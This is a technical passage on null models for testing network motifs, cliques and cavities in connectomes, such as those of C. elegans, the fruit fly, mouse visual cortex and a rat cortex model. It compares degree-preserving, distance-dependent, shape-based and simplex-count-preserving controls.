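Each of the three averages corresponds to one neuron in the feedforward loop. The source sends two connections, the middle neuron receives one and sends one, and the sink receives two. A density-matched graph has about ⟨K⟩³ feedforward loops. In a three-neuron cycle, every neuron receives one connection and sends one, so the expected number of cycles is ⟨RK⟩³/(3⟨K⟩³), compared with ⟨K⟩³/3 in a density-matched graph.

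The table shows the results of both formulas for networks in which half the neurons have an in-degree of 5 and half have 35, with out-degrees split the same way. The networks differ only in how these in-degrees and out-degrees are paired within neurons.

| In-degree and out-degree of the same neuron | Feedforward loops, relative to matched density | Three-neuron cycles, relative to matched density |
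|---|---|---|
| Equal (5 and 5, or 35 and 35) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Unrelated | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Opposed (5 and 35, or 35 and 5) | 1.0 | 0.08 |

With opposed degrees, few neurons both receive and send many connections, so the network has only a twelfth as many cycles as a density-matched graph, but about as many feedforward loops. Comparing the two graphs without accounting for degrees would make it look as if something else had suppressed cycles. *Feedback through graph motifs relates structure and function in complex networks* (Hu, Brunton and colleagues, 2016) proves a related result for chains, in which each neuron connects to the next. If all neurons have the same in-degree, or all have the same out-degree, chains of every length are exactly as common as the density implies.

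These formulas give counts that are too high when hubs are large for the size of the network, because they allow two hubs to share several connections. A network without duplicates allows only one in each direction. For the worm, Itzkovitz and colleagues calculated about 120 feedforward loops, and their simulations agreed to within 1% when they allowed duplicates. Without duplicates, the simulated average was 28% lower, close to the 88 to 90 that swapping gives, and in a network of web pages it was 74% lower. The formulas therefore explain where the triangles come from, but a significance test requires the swapped networks.

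### Triangles and open paths

Fixing the degrees also ties some motif counts together. Consider a neuron with k partners in an undirected network. It has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of partners. If the two partners in a pair connect to each other, the three neurons form a triangle. If they do not, they form an open path with the first neuron in the middle. Adding up the pairs for every neuron counts each open path once, at its middle, and each triangle three times, once at each corner:

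open paths + 3 × triangles = Σ k(k − 1)/2.

The right-hand side depends only on the degrees, so it is the same in the real network and in every randomised one. Each additional triangle therefore means exactly three fewer open paths. Wegner (2014) calls such relations conservation laws in *Motif Conservation Laws for the Configuration Model*.

The difference between the observed number of open paths and its null mean is therefore −3 times the corresponding difference for triangles. The standard deviation for open paths is 3 times that for triangles. Dividing one by the other cancels the 3 and leaves

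z(open paths) = −z(triangles).

In the earlier example of eight neurons and seven connections, only the four neurons of degree 3 have any pairs of partners, so the sum is 4 × 3 = 12. The observed network has four triangles and no open paths, and the twelve others with the same degrees each have two triangles and six open paths. The z-score is therefore 3.5 for triangles and −3.5 for open paths. A study that reports both an excess of triangles and a shortage of open paths is reporting the same finding twice. Reporting the global clustering coefficient, the share of partner pairs that connect to each other, also repeats this finding. With fixed degrees, the coefficient is the number of triangles divided by a constant, so it has the same z-score as the number of triangles.

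Directed networks have more relations of this kind. Six of the thirteen connected three-neuron motifs are open and seven are closed. If the null model also fixes each neuron's number of reciprocal partners, Wegner obtains six relations, one for each open motif, so the seven closed counts determine the six open ones. The z-scores of open and closed motifs tend to have opposite signs, but they are no longer exact opposites because an open motif can turn into several different closed ones. At most seven of the thirteen z-scores can vary independently.

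A similar law applies to four neurons. A neuron and any three of its partners form a star, so the number of stars centred on a neuron depends only on its degree. In an undirected network, a clique of four contains four stars, one centred on each neuron. An excess of four-neuron cliques must therefore come with fewer stars whose partners are not connected to each other, or fewer in which only some pairs of partners are connected.

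### Fans in two-sided networks

In some networks, the neurons are divided into two sides, and connections run only from one side to the other. Two adjacent layers of an artificial network are an example, even after pruning has removed many of the weights. A neuron's partners are all on the other side, so they cannot connect to each other. A neuron and any k of its partners therefore form a fan, a pattern with one neuron on one side and k on the other. A neuron of degree d has d(d − 1)/2 fans with two partners and d(d − 1)(d − 2)/6 with three, so a neuron with five partners has ten of each.

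The total number of fans is the sum of these numbers over all the neurons on one side. If the null model fixes the degrees exactly, every random network has the same total as the observed one. The null standard deviation is then zero, and the z-score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined rather than small. A program that prints a z-score or a p-value for fans either contains an error or uses another null model, such as the Chung–Lu model, in which the degrees, and therefore the number of fans, vary between random networks. If a null model fixes only one side's degrees exactly, fans centred on that side still can't be tested.

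Shao applied this identity to a network of 17 tourists, 80 sightseeing sites in Kyoto and 637 links from tourists to the sites they had rated. Of the three-node patterns, 84.7% were one tourist with two sites, and the rest were one site with two tourists. In an earlier, unpublished manuscript, Shao had contrasted this profile with that of a luxury-goods network, where 99.8% of the patterns were one item with two customers. The tourist percentages follow entirely from the two lists of degrees, so Shao withdrew the earlier interpretation. The identity also showed that the published fan counts in the luxury data would require at least 89,502 links between customers and items, but the source reported only 26,451 transactions.

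The counts of two four-node patterns in the tourist network can vary, and Shao tested both against 500 random networks. One is the four-cycle, in which two tourists have visited the same two sites. The network had 32,320 of these against a null mean of 32,120, a z-score of 1.0. The other is the open path, which is a four-cycle with one link missing. The network had 92,851 of these against a null mean of 95,094, a z-score of −5.8.

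Even this result was hard to interpret. Any link can serve as the middle of a three-link chain, and a link between a tourist of degree a and a site of degree b is the middle of (a − 1)(b − 1) chains. Each four-cycle contains four chains that are not open paths, so

open paths = Σ (a − 1)(b − 1) − 4 × four-cycles,

with the sum running over all links. Here this gives 222,131 − 4 × 32,320 = 92,851. Shao could therefore divide the shortage into 64% from the sum, which reflects how active tourists pair with popular sites, and 36% from the four-cycles. But leaving out a single tourist moved the first share anywhere between 37% and 117%. The shortage itself survived every such deletion, yet it was no longer significant when Shao counted only the higher ratings as links. A z-score of −5.8 showed that the degrees did not explain the count, but the data could not settle what did.

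### Permuting the connection matrix

Two simpler procedures look like degree-preserving randomisation but test something else. Both start from the connection matrix, where row i marks the neurons that neuron i connects to and column j marks the neurons that connect to neuron j.

The first procedure applies the same random permutation to the rows and columns of the adjacency matrix. This only renames the neurons, so the number of cliques, cavities and motifs doesn't change. Because every random copy matches the observed count, the procedure cannot test whether that count is high. It can test whether the wiring is related to a separate property of the neurons, such as cell type, because it breaks the match between each neuron's connections and that property.

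The second procedure permutes the rows and the columns independently. This preserves the lists of in-degrees and out-degrees but not each neuron's own pair, because a neuron can end up with one cell's out-degree and another's in-degree. A hub that sends and receives many connections usually loses one of the two roles. In the formula for feedforward loops, the permutation replaces ⟨RK⟩ by ⟨R⟩⟨K⟩ on average, which is the change from the first row of the table to the second. A network in which each neuron's in-degree and out-degree are both 5 or both 35, with otherwise random wiring, would appear to have 56% more feedforward loops than chance.

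Independent permutation can also place connections on the diagonal, where they join a neuron to itself. It preserves much that a null model should randomise, because each row moves as a unit. If two neurons shared seven targets, the two neurons that receive their rows will also share seven. Every random copy therefore keeps any excess of shared targets found in the real network, but loses the link between each neuron's in-degree and out-degree.

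## Controls for distance and neuron shape in connectomes

Degree-preserving randomisation can connect a neuron to any other in the tissue, even one its axon never comes near. Real neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. Some controls therefore account for neurons' positions, and a few also account for how their axons and dendrites branch.

### Why short connections produce cliques

Two neurons that are both close to a third are probably close to each other, so a preference for short connections produces triangles without any rule about groups of three.

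Itzkovitz and Alon, in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, calculate the size of this effect for neurons on a grid, where the probability of a connection falls with distance along a bell curve. If a two-dimensional grid has N neurons with a mean degree of ⟨k⟩, and R is the standard deviation of the bell curve in grid steps, then

E[triangles] = N⟨k⟩³ / (36πR²).

A density-matched graph has about ⟨k⟩³/6 triangles, and the preference for short connections multiplies that number by N/(6πR²). With N = 10,000 neurons, a mean degree ⟨k⟩ of 20 and a range R of 10 steps, the number of triangles rises from about 1,330 to 7,070, a factor of 5.3. For cliques of four, the corresponding formula gives an increase from 0.03 to 6.7, a factor of about 250.

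Fixing the degrees would not reveal the cause of the excess triangles. The grid's neurons all have similar numbers of connections, so degree-preserving randomisation produces about as many triangles as a density-matched graph, and 7,070 triangles would give a z-score above 100. The excess also depends on how much tissue the network covers. If the grid doubles in size while ⟨k⟩ and R stay the same, it has twice as many triangles, but the density-matched graph has no more than before. A larger reconstruction of the same kind of tissue can therefore show a larger excess even if its neurons connect in the same way.

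### The dispute over motifs in the worm

According to Itzkovitz and Alon, the researchers who mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986 suspected that its many triangles might only reflect dense wiring between nearby neurons. But when Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues reported the worm's motifs in 2002, they compared its network with randomised networks that did not account for the neurons' positions. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues objected in *Comment on "Network Motifs"* (2004) that such a test will find significant motifs even in a network wired at random, if its connections are mostly local.

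To demonstrate this, they built a toy network of 900 nodes on a 30-by-30 grid. The probability of a connection fell with distance along a bell curve, and no rule favoured any motif. They compared the network with 2,000 degree-preserving randomisations. Three motifs that Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues had found in excess in the worm were also in excess here, with z-scores above 2: the feedforward loop; the bi-fan, in which two neurons both connect to the same two targets; and the bi-parallel, in which one neuron connects to two others that both connect to a fourth.

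Artzy-Randrup and colleagues concluded that the worm's motifs were more likely to come from local wiring than from natural selection for their function. The toy network supports only the weaker conclusion that distance can produce these motifs. They did not fit its connection range to the worm, and they stressed that they were not trying to model the worm realistically. Even so, the network's overall profile of three-node motifs was reasonably similar to the worm's.

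They also examined networks that grow one node at a time, where each new node links preferentially to well-connected ones. Feedforward loops were significantly more common than in the randomised networks when links ran from older nodes to newer ones, and significantly rarer when each link had a random direction. Neither growth rule selects for or against motifs, so a significant result can come from the way a network grew.

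Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to comment on "network motifs"*. Itzkovitz and Alon, who both co-wrote the reply, examined the distance explanation in detail in their paper on geometric networks. Their main evidence against it is the ratio of three-neuron cycles to feedforward loops. If distance alone determines whether two neurons connect, each connection is equally likely to point either way, so the ratio is 1:3 regardless of how connection probability falls with distance. The ratio in the worm is about 1:22.

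A preferred direction of wiring could explain this gap. If neurons lie along a line and a share f of their connections point the same way, a triangle is a cycle with probability f(1 − f). A ratio of 1:22 then requires f to be about 95%. Unequal degrees could also explain the gap. In the earlier example where neurons with many inputs have few outputs, the ratio is about 1:36 without any rule about triangles.

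Because degrees affect this ratio, Itzkovitz and Alon also compare pairs of four-neuron patterns with identical degrees. Here the worm looks much more like a distance model. For one pair, the ratio is 0.84:1 in the worm, compared with 2:1 in the model without a preferred direction and 0.8:1 in the model with an extremely strong one. For another pair, it is 1:1.9 in the worm and 1:2 in the model without a preferred direction. Only the network of the worm's strong connections differs clearly, with a ratio of 0.08:1 for the first pair. Distance alone therefore does not reproduce the directions of the worm's connections, but these comparisons do not rule out a combination of distance, direction and degrees.

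### Fitting a distance-dependent control

To control for distance in a particular connectome, researchers estimate how quickly connection probability falls in that tissue. *Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity undergirds efficient, robust, and reliable neural codes* does this in four steps:

1. Measure the straight-line distance between the cell bodies of every pair of neurons.
2. Sort the pairs into distance bins and calculate the share of pairs in each bin that have a connection.
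3. Fit the curve p(d) = α·e^(−βd) to these shares, where α is the connection probability at distance zero and β is the rate at which it falls.
4. Connect every ordered pair independently, with the probability that the curve gives for its distance.

For mouse visual cortex, α is about 0.067 and β about 0.0118 per micrometre, so the connection probability is 6.7% at zero distance, 2.1% at 100 micrometres and 0.2% at 300. For a model of rat cortex, α is about 0.111 and β about 0.00705 per micrometre, which gives 11.1%, 5.5% and 1.3% at the same distances.

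A single curve does not account for direction in the tissue or cell type, and it gives neurons in similar positions similar degrees. *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* partly accounts for cell type by fitting separate curves for excitatory-to-excitatory, excitatory-to-inhibitory, inhibitory-to-excitatory, and inhibitory-to-inhibitory connections.

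The distance between cell bodies is also a poor measure in some animals. Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz (2025) explain in *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* that most cell bodies in the fruit fly lie at the surface of the brain, away from the axons and dendrites that form the synapses. Two neurons with distant cell bodies can therefore still meet deep inside the brain.

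### Directed simplices in four connectomes

The broadest comparison of these controls is in *Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity*, which Egas Santander and colleagues published in December 2024. They analysed four networks of neurons:

- the adult worm, with 2,186 connections
- the fruit-fly larva, with 2,956 neurons and 63,545 connections
- a central part of the MICrONS dataset, an electron-microscope reconstruction of mouse visual cortex, with 9,619 excitatory neurons and 520,477 connections
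- the central column of the Blue Brain Project's original model of rat somatosensory cortex, with 26,567 excitatory neurons and 6.7 million connections

They used five controls.

| Control | What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | Density | More simplices and more reciprocal connections in all four connectomes |
| Directed configuration model | In-degrees and out-degrees, approximately | More of both in all four |
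| Distance-dependent | Connection probability at each distance | More simplices in the mouse and the rat model; more reciprocal connections only in the mouse |
| Underlying graph | Which pairs connect, and the number of reciprocal connections | Reciprocal connections concentrate in high-dimensional simplices |
| Shuffled reciprocal connections | The same, and the directions of one-way connections | The same |

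The researchers applied the distance-dependent control only to the mouse and the rat model, because the distance between cell bodies may not be what matters in the worm and the fly larva. The excess of simplices was statistically significant in every dimension above 1. Therefore, neither unequal degrees alone nor distance alone can explain the excess in the mouse cortex or the rat model. For the worm and the fly larva, the comparison rules out only unequal degrees as a sufficient explanation.

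The degree control has fewer connections than the real network, which makes an excess of simplices slightly too easy to find. Egas Santander and colleagues shuffled the sources and targets of all connections independently, then deleted self-connections and duplicates. The deletions removed about 5% of the connections in the worm's random networks and about 1% in the others. A simplex of dimension 3 needs six connections and one of dimension 4 needs ten, so if the losses were spread evenly, the worm's controls would have about 26% too few simplices of dimension 3 and 40% too few of dimension 4. For the other networks, the figures would be about 6% and 10%.

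Reconstruction errors are another possible source of spurious simplices. Automated detection in the mouse dataset finds 89% of the synapses, 96% of its detections are correct, and it assigns the right partner in 98% of cases. Based on these rates, the researchers removed 4% of the connections, added 12% and shuffled 2%. The simplex counts barely changed.

The rat model is the one exception in the table, with no more reciprocal connections than its distance-dependent control. The control draws the connections in each direction independently, but nearby neurons have a high connection probability in both directions, so many pairs are reciprocal by chance. This accounts for the number of reciprocal connections in the rat model, but the model still has more simplices than the control. Extra reciprocal connections therefore cannot explain the rat model's excess simplices, although they may contribute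 to the excess in the mouse.

The last two controls test where the reciprocal connections lie. In all four connectomes, connections in higher-dimensional simplices are more likely to be reciprocal. When the researchers placed the same number of reciprocal connections at random among the connected pairs, connections in higher-dimensional simplices were less likely to be reciprocal.

Simplices are also unevenly distributed among neurons. For each neuron, Egas Santander and colleagues took its neighbourhood, the network of the neuron and all its partners, and measured how far the simplex counts were from those of a random network of the same size. The distribution of this measure had a longer tail of high values in every connectome than in the controls, including those that preserve degrees. A few neighbourhoods are therefore much more complex than most, and the number of partners does not account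 for this.

### Degrees and distance together

A network might have more simplices than a degree control and more than a distance control, but no more than a control that fixes both properties at once. This can happen in the earlier grid of 10,000 neurons if connections are directed and half the neurons, chosen at random, send and receive three times as many connections as the other half. Distance multiplies the expected number of directed simplices of dimension 2 by 5.3, and unequal degrees multiply it by about 2, so together they raise it about tenfold.

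This network would have about five times as many simplices as its degree control and twice as many as its distance control, although only degrees and distance determine its wiring. In dimension 3, it would have about 250 times as many as the degree control and 9 times as many as the distance control. Part of the excess that Egas Santander and colleagues found could arise in the same way, because they fixed degrees and distance only in separate controls. As a rough check, researchers could divide each control's simplex count by the density-matched count, multiply the two ratios, and compare the product with the same ratio for the real network. This check assumes that a neuron's degree is unrelated to its position.

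Some models control for both degree and distance. Itzkovitz and Alon analyse one in which each neuron has a specified out-degree and its targets depend on distance, but in-degrees are not fixed. The degree-and-distance control for brain regions could also work for neurons if the program accepted a double edge swap only when the two new connections were about as long as the two old ones.

### Controls built from neuron shapes

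Even an exact distance between cell bodies only roughly predicts whether two neurons can connect. If an axon grows mainly in one direction and reaches a neuron there, it probably also passes that neuron's neighbours, which are likely to connect to each other because they are close together. Axon direction can therefore produce cliques that a model based only on distance does not predict.

Kanari, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Of mice and men*, show how many simplices neuron position and shape can produce without any rule about groups. They filled model volumes of human and mouse cortex with reconstructed neurons at measured cell densities and found every place where an axon came within 2 micrometres of a dendrite. They then selected contacts at random until network density reached 4%. Directed simplices among pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, reached dimension 12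 in the human network and 9 in the mouse network. The human network also had about three times as many simplices, despite having fewer pyramidal cells (10,621 compared with 14,377).

The pyramidal cells had mean in-degrees of 538 in the human network and 712 in the mouse network. For density-matched graphs with these averages, the formula for directed simplices gives about 10 simplices of dimension 6 for the human network and 50 for the mouse network, and almost none of dimension 7 for either. Much of the difference may come from unequal degrees. The standard deviation of the in-degree was 46% of the mean in the human network and 34% in the mouse network, compared with about 4% in a density-matched graph.

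Kanari and colleagues attribute the difference between mice and humans to human dendrites, which branch more densely near the cell body. Scaling up mouse dendrites to human size did not reproduce the difference. Because they selected the contacts at random, they caution against comparing their connectivity directly with that of real circuits.

*Specific inhibition and disinhibition*, by Reimann and colleagues (2024), uses both a distance control and a shape-based control for mouse visual cortex. It divides the MICrONS data into 15 overlapping blocks of roughly 14,300 excitatory neurons each. The central block has 819,869 connections and contains directed simplices up to dimension 7, including 1,093 of dimension 6. A density-matched graph had no simplices above dimension 3, consistent with the formula's expected counts of about 150 for dimension 3 and 0.0005 for dimension 4. The distance-dependent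 controls also had significantly fewer simplices than the mouse cortex.

Missed synapses are an unlikely explanation. The researchers calculated that a random undirected graph would need about 13.7 million connections to contain a clique of eight neurons. The reconstruction would have to miss 94% of those connections to leave the observed number.

Their shape-based control was a newer model of rat cortex, whose connections come from contacts between axons and dendrites, without learning or other changes in the wiring. It too had many more simplices than the distance-dependent controls, so neuron shape can produce many of the simplices that distance alone does not. Above dimension 4, however, the mouse cortex had even more simplices than the model. Reimann and colleagues suggest that other mechanisms, such as plasticity, strengthen the patterns that neuron shapes produce. The comparison cannot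 isolate plasticity because the mouse data come from adult visual cortex, while the rat model represents juvenile somatosensory cortex.

The study also examined how the neurons of different simplices overlap. In dimension 6, about four times as many different neurons occupied the last position as the first, so a small group of sources feeds a larger group of targets. In the newer rat model the ratio never reached 1.5, and in the distance-dependent controls the two counts were almost equal. Single connections showed no such asymmetry in the mouse either.

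Connections with inhibitory neurons followed the same order. Neurons near the start of a simplex sent connections to many inhibitory neurons, and those near the end received connections from many. The effect was weaker in the newer rat model and absent in the distance-dependent controls. Neurons in simplices of dimension 6 also received connections from 90% more inhibitory neurons than other excitatory neurons did, and sent connections to 200% more. This increase is less surprising, because neurons with many connections tend to belong to many simplices and to have many partners of every kind, and a distance-dependent control does not preserve differences in how many connections neurons have.

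### Reciprocity and clustering in the whole fly brain

*Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 127,978 neurons of an adult fruit fly and 2.6 million connections of at least five synapses each. If one neuron connects to another, the second connects back with a probability of 13.8%, compared with 0.016% in a density-matched graph. The clustering coefficient is 0.048, about 150 times the value for a density-matched graph. Both figures are also higher than in a degree-preserving control.

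In this brain, more than 71% of connections link neurons within 50 micrometres of each other, although pairs that close make up less than 3% of all pairs. Nearby pairs therefore connect at least 79 times as often as distant ones. Lin and colleagues built a control with two distance zones, each with its own connection probability, and the real brain still had higher reciprocity and clustering than this control.

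Two zones control for distance much more coarsely than a fitted curve. Under this control, all pairs in the near zone have the same chance of connecting, so any effect of distance within the zone counts as an excess. The study also reports a small-world coefficient of 141, reflecting high clustering and short paths. The comparison graph matches only density, so local wiring and unequal degrees both contribute to the coefficient.

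### Distance rules for brain regions

Researchers have tested distance more directly in networks whose nodes are whole brain regions. Horvát, Gămănuț and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial Embedding and Wiring Cost Constrain the Functional Layout*, used the exponential distance rule, under which the number of axons falls exponentially with their length. Axons averaged about 1.3 millimetres in mouse cortex and 5.3 in macaque cortex. To build a random network, their program draws a length from this distribution, picks two regions about that far apart and adds a connection in a random direction. It repeats this until the network reaches the observed density, and the number of times a connection is added becomes its weight.

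Horvát and colleagues then asked which rate of decline made the model best match each property of the real network. For the mouse, the best rates for three-region motifs and clique sizes were close to the rate they had measured from axons. They were therefore testing for agreement with a spatial model, not for structure beyond what it predicts. The distance rule reproduced much of the higher-order structure of this 33-region network.

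Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz repeated the test on 75 regions of the fly brain, where 85% of the possible connections exist. They measured the rate of decline from 103,179 neurons and generated 1,000 random networks for each rate they tried. At the measured rate, the model reproduced the frequencies of triangular motifs and the number of cliques with three to eight regions, but not the number of very large cliques. The fly brain has 31 cliques of 43 regions. Together they cover 53 regions, which have 98% of the possible connections among them.

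They conclude that something besides geometry must make the largest cliques so frequent. Unequal degrees may be one cause, because the model does not reproduce each region's degree, and the best-connected regions in such a dense network could form a core of this kind. The model also does not reproduce the strong asymmetry between the weights of connections in opposite directions.

In *Cliques and Cavities in the Human Connectome*, Sizemore, Giusti and colleagues (2016) compared the human brain network with a control that minimises wiring. They scanned eight adults three times each and averaged the results into a network of 83 regions, keeping the strongest connections up to a density of 25%. In the control networks, each connection's weight is the inverse of the distance between its two regions, so the same threshold keeps the closest 25% of pairs and no long connections.

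Sizemore and colleagues describe the cliques inconsistently. In the abstract, they report more large cliques in the human brain than in the control, but in the results section they report smaller maximal cliques in the brain (a maximal clique is one that no larger clique contains). The control also had an excess of maximal cliques with eight regions. The result for cavities is clearer. As they added connections from strongest to weakest, substantially fewer long-lasting cavities appeared in the brain than in the control.

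Such a difference shows only that the brain does not use the shortest possible connections, which other evidence already suggests. *Spatial Embedding Imposes Constraints on the Network Architectures of Neural Systems* (Stiso and Bassett, 2018) reports calculations in which rearranging the areas of macaque cortex cuts wiring cost by 32% and rearranging the worm's neurons cuts it by 48%. A control with the observed mixture of short and long connections would better test whether connection lengths explain the human cavities.

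### Excitatory and inhibitory motifs in the worm

Another way to control for distance is to keep the wiring fixed and randomise something else. *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, published in May 2026, labels the worm's 3,638 chemical connections as excitatory, inhibitory or unknown. The control keeps every connection, so it preserves all degrees and connection lengths. It shuffles neurotransmitters among the neurons and recalculates the signs from the receptors on the receiving cells. The comparison therefore tests whether certain signs occur together in a motif, but not whether the worm has too many motifs of a given shape.

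Labeling the connections gives 710 possible three-neuron motifs. In the count that includes partial motifs, 49 were significantly more common than in 1,000 shuffled networks and 8 were rarer. The motifs with the highest z-scores typically had a single inhibitory connection that provided negative feedback.

Shuffling neurotransmitters creates more pairings with no matching receptor, so the random networks contain more connections of unknown sign and fewer excitatory ones than the worm's network. This alone makes motifs made only of known signs rarer in the random networks. The researchers therefore also shuffled the signs directly, which keeps the number of each kind the same. All but one of the significant partial motifs remained significant.

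In further tests, they assigned signs to the unknown connections at random and changed 10% of the predicted signs. Between 75% and 80% of the over-represented motifs remained over-represented. The most notable exception was the coherent positive feedforward loop, in which the direct and indirect routes both have an excitatory effect. The controls could swap neurotransmitters between neurons regardless of type or position, so some of the remaining motifs may arise because neurons of the same type share a neurotransmitter and connect to similar partners.

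| Finding | Strictest control passed | Control not tried in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Excess feedforward loops in the worm | Degrees and reciprocal partners | Degrees and distance together |
| Excess simplices in the worm and fly larva | Degrees, approximately | Any distance control |
| Excess simplices in mouse cortex and the rat model | Degrees and distance, separately | Degrees and distance together |
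| Excess reciprocal connections in the rat model | Degrees; not distance | Degrees and distance together |
| More targets than sources in mouse simplices | Distance, fitted by cell class | Degrees and distance together |
| High reciprocity and clustering in the fly brain | Degrees and two distance zones, separately | A fitted distance curve with degrees fixed |
| Very large cliques among fly brain regions | Exponential distance rule | The same rule with each region's degree fixed |
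| Fewer long-lasting cavities in the human brain | Wiring minimisation | Random networks with the observed connection lengths |
| Signed motifs in the worm | All wiring fixed, signs shuffled | Shuffling only among neurons of similar type and position |

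## Controls that keep the number of cliques

A cavity needs cliques around it, so a network with many more cliques than its control will usually have more cavities. In an undirected network, for example, the smallest two-dimensional cavity is shaped like an octahedron and needs eight cliques of three neurons. Unger and Krebs (2023), in *MCMC Sampling of Directed Flag Complexes with Fixed Undirected Graphs*, apply this point to the worm, which has more high-dimensional simplices and cavities than the density-matched random graph of Reimann and colleagues. The two findings are not independent, because the random graph has almost no high-dimensional simplices to form cavities. As with the rat model, a fair test needs random networks with as many simplices as the real one.

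Researchers have long fixed the counts of small patterns to test larger ones. When Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues tested four-neuron motifs in 2002, their random networks also kept the counts of three-neuron motifs. *A Guide to Higher-Order Homophily* (2026) describes a general version called the dK-series, in which each successive control places stricter constraints on degrees and subgraph counts.

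### Cavities that follow from the simplex counts

Simplex counts alone can guarantee that a network has cavities. Unger and Krebs analysed layers 1 to 4 of the Blue Brain Project's rat model. This circuit has 12,519 neurons, 1,431,930 connections, 6,707,181 directed simplices of dimension 2 and 2,816,544 of dimension 3. It has three separate pieces, so it has 1,431,930 − 12,519 + 3 = 1,419,414 independent loops.

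If we add the simplices of dimension 2 one at a time, each either fills a loop or completes a closed shell. At most 1,419,414 of them can fill loops, so at least 5,287,767 complete shells. A simplex of dimension 3 can fill at most one shell, which leaves at least 2,471,223 shells empty. The simplex counts therefore account for 92% of the circuit's 2,689,400 two-dimensional cavities, however the neurons are wired. In the other dimensions, the counts allow a much wider range of cavity numbers, and only a comparison with random networks can show how many to expect.

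### Randomising direction at fixed simplex counts

Unger and Krebs start from the real network and change it step by step, because drawing random networks and keeping those with the right simplex counts would take far too long. The worm's simplex counts lie hundreds of standard deviations from the mean, even among random networks with the same connected pairs. Their program preserves which pairs of neurons connect and the total number of directed connections, as do the direction-only controls in *Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity*.

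1. Choose one of four moves at random. With a probability of 10%, reverse a one-way connection. With a probability of 10%, move a reciprocal connection, by deleting one direction from a reciprocal pair and adding the missing direction to a one-way pair. With a probability of 60%, permute a clique, so that its neurons trade places in its pattern of connections. With a probability of 20%, let two cliques of the same size exchange their patterns.
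2. Recount the simplices around the changed connections.
3. If the count in any dimension falls outside a set of wide limits, undo the move. Count the unchanged network as a step.
4. Save the network after about 2E·log₂E steps, where E is the number of connections, then continue. For the worm, this is 48,704 steps.
5. At the end, discard every saved network whose simplex count differs from the real one by more than 1% in any dimension.

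Reversing a single connection can easily destroy a large simplex. Permuting a clique is safer because it only renames the neurons, so the number of simplices within the clique stays the same. The count can still change in other cliques that share some of its connections. Exchanging the connection patterns of two cliques moves many reciprocal connections at once, which would otherwise take a long series of small moves.

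The limits during the walk are wider than 1% because tighter limits could confine the program to a few similar networks. If every pair in a clique of seven neurons has a reciprocal connection, the clique contains 5,040 simplices of dimension 6, and deleting one direction of one connection removes half of them. The worm has 901 such simplices. The program accepts up to 2,691 during the walk, but the final filter keeps only networks with 891 to 910.

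The method is slow, and few of the networks it generates pass the filter. The worm's neural network has 155 simplices of dimension 7, so the filter accepts only networks with 153 to 157. Eight days on a 32-core processor produced 1.28 million saved networks, of which 2,408 passed. For the rat model, 24 days of computing produced 9,600 networks, of which 407 passed.

### Fewer cavities than expected

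The table compares the real networks with those that passed the filter. The null columns give the mean, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Dimension | Worm | Worm null | z-score | Rat model | Rat null | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 | 217 (6.6) | −5.2 | 13,748 | 16,300 (176) | −14.5 |
| 2 | 249 | 283 (15) | −2.3 | 2,689,400 | 2,672,650 (12,611) | 1.3 |
| 3 | 134 | 201 (22) | −3.0 | 41,990 | 119,456 (13,715) | −5.6 |
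| 4 | 105 | 134 (27) | −1.1 | 70 | 460 (132) | −3.0 |
| 5 | 63 | 92 (21) | −1.4 | 0 | 2 (2) | −1.0 |
| 6 | 19 | 9.8 (6.6) | 1.4 | | | |
| 7 | 5 | 1.3 (1.4) | 2.6 | | | |

In several dimensions, an excess of cavities relative to density-matched graphs becomes a shortage relative to random networks with the same simplex counts. A density-matched graph of the worm's size would contain only about three directed simplices of dimension 3, and so at most a handful of three-dimensional cavities. The worm's network has 134 such cavities, but random networks with its simplex counts have 201 on average. A density-matched graph of the rat circuit would contain about 14,300 simplices of dimension 3, and at most that many three-dimensional cavities. The circuit has 41,990, about a third of the number in the count-preserving null.

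The worm still has more cavities than expected only in dimensions 6 and 7. Unger and Krebs describe both differences as significant, but the z-score in dimension 6 is only 1.4. In dimension 7, the random networks average 1.3 cavities, and counts this small do not follow a bell curve, so the z-score of 2.6 is hard to interpret.

Unger and Krebs suggest that the rat circuit has few cavities because most of its connections run from lower to higher layers. If all connections followed a single order of the neurons, every clique would be a directed simplex and no three-neuron cycle would stay open. Their control does not preserve any preferred direction between layers, so a control that did could test this explanation.

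The 1% tolerance affects the rat result more than its size suggests. In any network, the number of neurons minus the number of connections, plus the number of simplices of dimension 2, minus the number of dimension 3, and so on, equals β₀ − β₁ + β₂ − β₃ + …. For the real circuit, both sums are 2,633,735. The average Betti numbers of the random circuits give 2,537,355, which is close to 2,536,839, the lowest total the tolerance permits. The random circuits must therefore have nearly 1% fewer simplices of dimension 2 than the real one (about 67,000 fewer) and nearly 1% more of dimension 3 (about 28,000 more).

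These two changes lower the total by about 95,000, so there must be more cavities in odd dimensions or fewer in even ones. The random circuits have 77,466 more three-dimensional cavities than the real circuit, and the tolerance alone could explain that gap. It could also explain the gap of 2,552 in dimension 1, if one in 26 of the missing simplices leaves a loop open. The tolerance is unlikely to explain the worm's shortage in dimension 1. The worm's random networks have at most 44 fewer simplices of dimension 2 than the worm, and at least 34 of those missing would have to leave a loop open, but the worm has about 2.5 simplices of dimension 2 for every filled loop.

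The control randomises only the direction of connections, so it cannot test whether the pattern of connected pairs is unusual. Every random network has the same undirected flag complex as the real one, and therefore the same undirected Betti numbers. The control fixes each neuron's number of partners but not its in-degree or out-degree, and a neuron can belong to more or fewer directed simplices than in the real network. Unger and Krebs acknowledge that fixing each neuron's participation might give different results.

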